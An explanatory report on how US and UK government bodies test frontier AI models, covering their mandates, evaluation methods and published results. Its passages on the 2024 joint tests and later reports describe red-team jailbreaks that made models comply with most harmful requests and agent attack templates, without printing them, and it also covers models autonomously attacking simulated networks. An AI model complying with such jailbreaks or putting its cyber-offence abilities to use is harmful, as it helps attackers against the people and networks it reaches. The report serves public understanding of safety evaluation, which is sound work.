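# Who tests frontier AI for governments: intelligence agencies, national laboratories and AI safety institutes

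## What it takes for a government to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States and Britain have tested these models for abilities that could cause serious harm, mainly the ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model. Britain has assigned the work to one institute, while the United States has divided it among an intelligence agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and a small office in the Commerce Department, and has changed that division more than once.

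### The testing bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, is part of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. It works mainly on foreign targets but also protects the government's classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, is part of that protective work. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the office promotes secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. This is different from testing what an attacker could do with a commercial model.

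The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, which independent operators run on its behalf. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on American nuclear weapons under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). They are research institutions with a mainly domestic mission. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, notes in its June 2026 guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that these laboratories also have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

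The Commerce Department's centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and so answers to the secretary of commerce. It works mainly with American industry. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations among the centre's tasks, which also cover the systems of foreign adversaries.

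Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a civilian research organisation inside the government. It answers to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, because the prime minister broke up its old department. It studies risks to the public in Britain and tests both American and Chinese models. It does no spying, though its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

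### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. CAISI's January 2026 draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the simplest kind into three stages: setting the objective and choosing the tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Testing a frontier model also requires many decisions before the first stage, starting with which version of the model the evaluators get.

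Developers usually train the public version of a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous exchanges. Both get in the way of measurement, because a refusal doesn't show evaluators what the model could do if a determined user found a way past it. AISI therefore asked developers, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), for both the public version and a "helpful only" version without the training to refuse. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material).

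Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The American models still had some safeguards when CAISI compared them with a Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Their outer filters were off but their trained refusals were still in place, so some of their ability may have stayed hidden.

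Evaluators should choose tasks based on a risk model, which describes the steps by which someone could use AI to cause harm. They cannot ask an AI model to help build a real weapon and see whether the weapon works, so they use substitute tasks and have to check that these resemble the real ones. In cybersecurity, a common substitute is the "capture the flag" task, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses. In biology and chemistry, evaluators grade the model's answers to questions or have experts probe it over many hours.

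Testers can also measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. One group of volunteers uses the model and another uses, for example, an internet search, on a harmless task that requires similar skills. These studies come closest to answering the question a government cares about, but they are slow. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that a light automated check took one to two weeks, including the report, while testing with expert probing and uplift studies could take several weeks. To save time, its staff wrote and reviewed their methods and a draft report before the model arrived.

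Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They refine their instructions, give the model a command line or other software, and build a "scaffold" around it, a program that lets it act, see the result and try again. They may also run many attempts and keep the best. Research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* found gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training, so a test with too little elicitation can make a new model seem no more capable than an older one.

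A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Suppose a government gives a model 20 hacking tasks and decides beforehand that solving half of them would be cause for alarm. In a weak test, evaluators use the public version and allow one try at each task, with a limit of 2 million tokens per try. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure its computing budget.) The model refuses six tasks, runs out of tokens on ten and solves four, or 20 per cent. In a strong test, evaluators switch off the safeguards, add hacking tools, raise the limit to 50 million tokens and allow ten tries at each task. The model now solves the original four, three of the six it had refused and seven of the ten it had left unfinished, for a total of 14, or 70 per cent, which is above the threshold for alarm.

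Repetition alone can make a model much more likely to succeed. A model that solves a task in one try out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Whether to count that as a success depends on what the test is for. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for measuring the best case, because what a model can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common. That seems right for early warning, but less obviously right for predicting attacks on a guarded network, where nine failures might alert the defenders before the tenth try.

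A model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warned that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cyber tasks that the best models could finish four times out of five. With 2.5 million tokens, these were tasks that would take a person about two hours, and with 50 million, 14 hours. The effect was strong where a model could check its own work, as in programming, but on a set of health questions the models stopped improving within the usual budget.

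Even the high-budget scores can understate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple scaffold. Budgets are also hard to compare between testers. For example, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI capped one set of capture-the-flag tasks at a million "weighted" tokens, a unit that gives most of the text a model reads a small fraction of the weight of the text it writes.

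A raw score also needs a baseline, which may be other models, people of a given skill or people using ordinary tools. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range in one of ten attempts.

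The two institutes took one success in ten to mean that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They also noted that the range had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal. The science is weakest at this last step, judging from a test score how dangerous a model is. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe. It hoped to set in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, so that nobody could argue the threshold away afterwards.

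### Testing a model and assessing one from outside

When evaluators cannot run a model, a government has to rely on an intelligence assessment, which is a judgement about an actor's capabilities or intentions based on collected information rather than on testing the system itself. Analysts might work from intercepted messages, chip purchases, published research or a human source. They may conclude that a foreign laboratory probably has a model able to hack into power stations, but they cannot give a test result, such as 14 tasks solved out of 20.

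Governments can test Chinese models as well as American ones, rather than relying only on intelligence about them. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without going through the company. Kimi K3 was harder to test because its weights were not yet public when the joint report came out. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Its overall cyber rating was based on a single set of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

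Government testers cannot test a Chinese model that stays inside its developer's own data centre. Intelligence agencies are responsible for collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, and the director of national intelligence sets the priorities under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, according to Horizon. Testers also cannot test an American model that its developer keeps to itself, and in that case the law limits what the intelligence agencies may do.

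### Five requirements

A testing body first needs access to the model. In the United States, access has depended on voluntary agreements, under which the Commerce centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In August the NSA's deputy director called for access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Testers also need to trust developers. UK AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, since a company that knows the questions could, deliberately or not, train its next model to pass them.

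Testing also requires specialist knowledge, some of it secret. Building a good risk model may require knowing how real attackers work, or at which step amateurs usually fail when making a weapon. Most of the people who know this work in intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, and they cannot simply share it with a civilian office. The Commerce centre has partly addressed this by convening TRAINS, an interagency taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, since November 2024. The centre's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

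Third, testers need computing power and staff. AISI put the average cost of a run at about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the 200 runs in the hypothetical strong test would cost around $2,000. Costs add up because testers must run many tasks many times for every new model, and employ people who can build the tasks and interpret the results. In mid-2026 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

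American capacity is harder to judge. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test top models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. That is plausible for encryption but goes too far for testing in general, since the Commerce centre has done 40 evaluations and the weapons laboratories have expertise in fields outside the NSA's specialty.

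To test frontier models, a government body needs both the capacity and a mandate, the legal or presidential authority that gives it the task. The Energy Department's laboratories have scientists, supercomputers and experience of evaluation, but President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on frontier models (EO 14409) gave the department no task. According to Horizon, the same order lets the NSA director decide which models count as "covered" for a voluntary review and gives NIST only a consulting role.

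Finally, someone has to be able to use the results. A testing body can report flaws to the developer, warn ministers, brief other agencies, publish, or hold up a release if it has the power. A detailed public report on how a model helps attackers may itself help them, but outsiders can't check the work if the report is secret. The Commerce centre has published assessments of Chinese models, including scores and methods. The NSA's reviews are secret, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly.

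None of the American bodies has all five in full. The agency that knows the most secrets about cyberattacks exists mainly to watch foreign countries. The civilian office with the longest record of agreements with developers leads only unclassified evaluations, and the laboratories that know most about nuclear weapons wait for others to assign them work. Does separating foreign intelligence from the testing of domestic models leave important systems or questions unassessed? Would a different division of the work do better?

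## 2023 to early 2025: Washington divides testing by type of risk

When the NSA founded its AI Security Center in September 2023, its leaders worried more about dangers to American AI than dangers from it. NSA staff had concluded in a study that AI model theft and sabotage were a major national security problem. According to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, put the new office inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The NSA uses that centre to help defence companies protect themselves against foreign hackers.

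Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). The Washington Times (2023) reported that the NSA's new AI Security Center would develop ways of evaluating AI, but mainly for tools that the national security agencies wanted to use themselves. Testers of such a tool want to know whether an enemy could corrupt it or make it leak secrets.

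### A reporting duty and a civilian institute

A month later, President Biden addressed the misuse of commercial models in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report what they were training, how they protected the weights and what their own safety tests had found (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set other thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

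Biden also gave agencies deadlines for preparatory work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model do harm. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI could help people make such weapons, with biological weapons as the priority. None of these provisions named the NSA, and none set up a routine for officials to test each new model before its release.

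That job went to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the administration set up within NIST after the order. The institute had to negotiate for access, and on 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the companies would also work with the institute on methods of evaluating and reducing risks, but it mentions no right for the institute to delay a release.

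Britain was further along. UK AISI had tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain and the United States had agreed in April to develop tests together, so the Americans could draw on British work from the start.

### Who was to test what under NSM-25

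The 2023 order also required a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the memorandum defined frontier models by their performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments, not by computing power.

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) divided the testing by subject and secrecy. US AISI would lead unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and of the dangers of systems acting on their own. Where appropriate, it would also look at risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified cyber tests to measure how much misuse of a model could speed up an attack.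 This was a new kind of work for the center, which was founded to protect AI from spies.

The Energy Department, mostly through NNSA, became responsible for all nuclear and radiological testing, both classified and unclassified. Its staff were to build automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers. They also had to find technical and legal ways to move a company's model quickly into a government facility, where they could use "restricted data", the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons. They would test each model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more capable.

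The Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI were to write a joint roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing, with no single agency in the lead. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, and the Energy Department would start a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities.

NSM-25 set these deadlines for testing and related safety work:

| Deadline | Body | Task |
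|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests for help with cyberattacks |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department, through NNSA | Seek to be able to run rapid nuclear and radiological tests |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | US AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks; develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and programming |
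| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy Department | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | National Science Foundation | Seek to bring researchers and publishers together on how to publish biological and chemical models safely |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy Department, Homeland Security, US AISI | Write the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
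| 21 June 2025 (240 days) | Defense, Health and Energy Departments, among others | Support the use of AI and supercomputers for biosafety and biosecurity |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | US AISI | Send the president a first annual report on findings and methods |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | Send the president a first annual nuclear assessment; start the chemical and biological pilot project |
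| 17 April 2026 (540 days) | White House offices | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

US AISI was also to be the developers' main point of contact with the government. It would arrange voluntary tests before and after release. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI would tell the developer and pass on advice for reducing the risk. Agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to send it the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Agencies could still test models they were thinking of buying, and US AISI had no say over AI for the government's own national security use.

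### The case for the division and its weak points

Biden explained the split only briefly, saying that agencies should do classified testing in "appropriate areas of expertise". Secrecy was presumably another reason. A weapons designer at Los Alamos cannot share the answers to test questions about bombs with a NIST official who lacks clearance, so it is safer to bring the model to the people who hold the secrets.

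Developers would deal mainly with one office instead of several agencies, each asking for its own access. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* presented this role as the main news for the institute. Companies with customers abroad could probably also work more easily with a measurement agency than with a spy agency. In a collection of reactions at Just Security, the law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House legal adviser, counted the NSA's classified cyber tests among the memorandum's valuable requirements.

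But the arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill. US AISI's duty to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the Energy Department's 30-day time limit began only once NNSA had received a model. The testing provisions gave no agency the power to demand access to a model or delay its release, whatever the test results.

A single point of contact could also hinder a serious warning. Suppose the NSA used a secret technique to show that a model could break into military networks. Civilian officials would have to tell the developer enough to fix the problem without revealing the technique. The rule on sharing results within 30 days would help little, because secrecy rules took priority over it.

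The arrangements for testing biological weapons risks were the weakest, although these risks had been the priority in the 2023 order. The roadmap was due three months after the NSA's deadline to be ready, and the pilot project five months after it, but neither required anyone to test a model. Such tests might look to other countries like work on offensive weapons, so the roadmap had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

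The timetable also required the NSA to be ready two months before US AISI's guidance on testing was due, and that guidance had to build on a NIST draft from July 2024, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2024). A commentator in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) questioned how the deadlines for testing and for guidance would fit together.

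The testing provisions hardly covered foreign models, apart from briefly mentioning open-weight ones. Biden separately gave National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days, until 22 January 2025, to review whether intelligence priorities did enough to identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. No agency was publicly assigned to test Chinese models alongside American ones. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, so the full set of assignments may have focused less on American models than the public ones did.

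### TRAINS

US AISI tried to join the parts by convening the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024, with itself in the chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from four departments:

- Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
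- Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten participating laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. All three weapons laboratories therefore belonged to the taskforce from the start.

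Members would lend experts, equipment and other resources, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work would include critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as the risks that Biden had assigned to particular agencies. This could ease the secrecy problem, since an NSA specialist can help choose realistic tasks for an unclassified test without explaining how the NSA knows they are realistic. But the announcement mentioned no budget for the taskforce and no power for the chair to make other agencies contribute. The NSA was also the only intelligence agency listed as a member.

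### The joint tests of late 2024

The day before the TRAINS announcement, US AISI and UK AISI published results from their first joint pre-release test of a model. The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier, on 22 October. On 18 December the institutes published results for o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. Both developers saw findings before releasing their models. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

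Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared their findings. In many tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the model in a simple scaffold so that it could work as an agent. Staff first used a separate set of tasks to find and fix faults in the set-up.

US AISI tested cyber abilities with 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that they were less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Both counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. In the second exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ended each try at the American challenges after 100 messages.

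The main scores come from the technical reports and from two overviews, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
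| Cyber, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI; 100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model appeared to be a major advance. o1 solved 18 of the 40 American cyber challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved, while the best of the other models solved 14. The upgraded Sonnet led at apprentice level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience, by solving five of 14 tasks where the older Sonnet had solved four.

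The scores were also unstable. The upgraded Sonnet was a comparison model in the o1 report, where its score on the apprentice tasks was 46 per cent, up from 36 per cent in its own report. Its average on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57 per cent to 49 or less. The model was the same, but the institutes had dropped one of the apprentice tasks and adapted their scaffolds for o1. Even o1's own apprentice score is unclear, since it is 46 per cent in the technical report's summary but 36 per cent in its detailed results and in NIST's overview. A ten-point gap in the table is therefore weak evidence that one model was better than another.

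For biology, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research, including DNA sequences, laboratory protocols and figures in scientific papers. Sonnet did worse than human experts on three of the five sets of questions and about as well on one. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, and o1 with similar tools came close to the experts. None of the questions were about biological weapons. UK AISI kept its own biology results private.

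The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and found them weak. UK AISI's staff had written a jailbreak for the older Sonnet, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse. They used it unchanged on the new Sonnet, with a public set of harmful requests. The model complied 78 per cent of the time on a single try, and with 98 per cent of the requests at least once in five tries. On another set of harmful tasks, a simple template for attacking models that work as agents raised compliance from 13 to 84 per cent.

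In both reports, the institutes warned against treating the results as a sign of whether a model was safe to release. They had brief access to the models and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so users with more time would probably get more out of the models. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble using tools, and UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities.

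The British difficulty scale ran up to level 6, which corresponded to the skills of a well-resourced state. Only two tasks in the o1 exercise reached level 4, the level of a cybersecurity expert, and none went higher. The results therefore could not show whether o1 would help a state's hackers, which is where the NSA's knowledge would matter most.

NSA specialists did take part in the o1 test. They and colleagues from CISA read transcripts of the models' attempts at the American challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the results meant for real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. The NSA specialists advised civilians on this unclassified test of an American model, as the founders of TRAINS had intended, but did not run it.

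### Which tasks the agencies completed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. His party's election platform had promised the revocation. This removed the basis for the companies' reporting duty a month before the NSA's and NNSA's first deadlines under NSM-25. The memorandum stayed in force until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026, after every deadline in it had passed.

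The most clearly completed task is US AISI's duty to pursue tests of two frontier models before their release. The o1 test counts, but strictly speaking the Sonnet test does not, because Anthropic had released the model before Biden signed. The Commerce centre's later total of more than 40 evaluations makes it very likely that its staff completed two such tests, though perhaps not by April 2025. The centre's draft guide to automated benchmarks covered some of the same topics as the guidance due that month, but it came out nine months late.

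There is little public evidence for the other tasks. The NSA's reading of the o1 transcripts shows that its specialists had begun to look at commercial models, but nothing public confirms that they could run rapid classified tests by February 2025. The Energy Department's laboratories did test commercial models for nuclear risks from 2024 onwards. The department's annual assessments and US AISI's reports were meant for the president, and the chemical and biological roadmap was meant for the national security adviser, so outsiders cannot easily check whether officials ever delivered them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned US AISI into CAISI by the time the first annual reports were due in July 2025.

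## 2023 to 2026: Britain builds one civilian institute with links to intelligence

Britain started with a new civilian team rather than assigning the work to existing agencies. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and he soon put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

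Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and argued that only governments could run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. Britain gave the testing to the new institute and expected other parts of government to supply it with secret information, whereas Biden later left classified tests to the agencies that already held such knowledge.

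### A new name and a new department

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He wanted it to concentrate on national security and crime, and to leave out bias and free speech. But in a letter to Parliament about the institute, he cited a warning from an international report led by Bengio that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Its website also features a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people.

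Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office within weeks. In the same reform he put the Cabinet Office in charge of getting civil servants to use AI, according to the UK government, and created an AI Taskforce in his office to run the overall strategy. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, who can act on its warnings. But its parent department also promotes the technology it tests, and ministers there may not always welcome bad news about it.

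In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier.

### Money, computers and legal powers

The science department, DSIT, planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, before Burnham broke up the department. Inflation would also reduce the value of a flat budget while the number of models to test grew. Burnham's government has since added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement gave no figure for the institute's share.

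The institute has priority access to public computers including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that DSIT and the University of Bristol launched in July 2025. These machines help most with open-weight models. Developers normally keep the weights of their closed models on their own servers, so more computing power doesn't by itself let the institute test the most capable systems.

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that only new legislation could change that. Kyle promised in November 2024 to make the developers' voluntary testing commitments binding, but two years later the institute still relied on the companies' goodwill. The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute and another with OpenAI in July 2025, and the institute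 has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American owner.

Ministers are considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Better reporting would help them learn from failures, but it would not give testers a right to see a model before its release.

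### Who leads on what

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that protects British networks and advises the public. GCHQ therefore combines spying with defence, as the NSA does, but the civilian institute tests commercial models and GCHQ only supports it.

The institute has two scientific partnerships in defence and security. One is with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. The other is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, UK AISI, universities and companies.

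| Body | Type of body | Main role in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Civilian institute in the Cabinet Office | Tests models and their safeguards; studies how to keep AI under control |
| GCHQ | Signals-intelligence agency | Collects intelligence on foreign states and hackers |
| NCSC | Part of GCHQ | Judges how attackers use AI; helps organisations defend themselves |
| Dstl | Defence ministry's science laboratory | Works with UK AISI on frontier AI risks that matter to defence |
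| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Partnership of government, universities and companies | Researches threats to AI systems and threats from them |

The institute and the NCSC are also working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Neither body could easily plan for this alone, because the work draws on both the institute's knowledge of how agents behave in tests and the NCSC's knowledge of how organisations cope with attacks.

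Some of the links to intelligence have been personal, which makes them quick to set up, but the government can lose them whenever someone changes jobs. AISI lists people from the national security community among its policy and operations staff, and Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to be its interim director. By September 2026 de Zoete, a former adviser to Sunak on AI, had replaced Beaumont, and he now runs the institute with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up these full-time jobs at the end of September to become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

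It is not public how much classified material reaches the institute's testers, and it is unclear how far the defence partnership has influenced their work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that security flaws in the models could themselves threaten national security. The government had described the partnership's purpose more narrowly, as assessing risks. Still, a tester that helped the armed forces adopt AI could come under pressure to approve it.

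### The tests of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half of the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

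Safeguards were also improving, but testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system they examined. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took them ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That would discourage a casual user, but perhaps not a determined group with expert help.

The trade association techUK reported in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that by April 2026 the institute had found frontier capabilities were doubling every four months rather than eight. That is eightfold growth in a year, compared with almost threefold at the slower rate.

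That month the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but considered too powerful for general release. The testers used capture-the-flag challenges and a cyber range that simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. The model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No earlier model had completed this range.

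The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the separate challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The improvement on simulated attacks is more worrying, because a real attacker has to connect many steps and recover from mistakes. However, the range had no active defenders, as in the later Kimi K3 test.

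In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, and a second range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The success on Cooling Tower is the clearer sign of progress. The rise from three to six on the 32-step range could easily be chance, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Still, the two tests show that a result can go out of date within a month, even when the model keeps its name.

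Within days, ministers cited the April result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April. They told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than earlier models, and warned that AI was starting to do work for which criminals had previously needed rare expertise. The institute had published its main scores and the limits of its test, so outsiders could judge whether the warning went too far.

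The institute has also estimated how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download, might gain such abilities. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Restricting access to a dangerous model therefore gives defenders some time to fix their systems, but probably less than a year.

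### What intelligence adds to the tests

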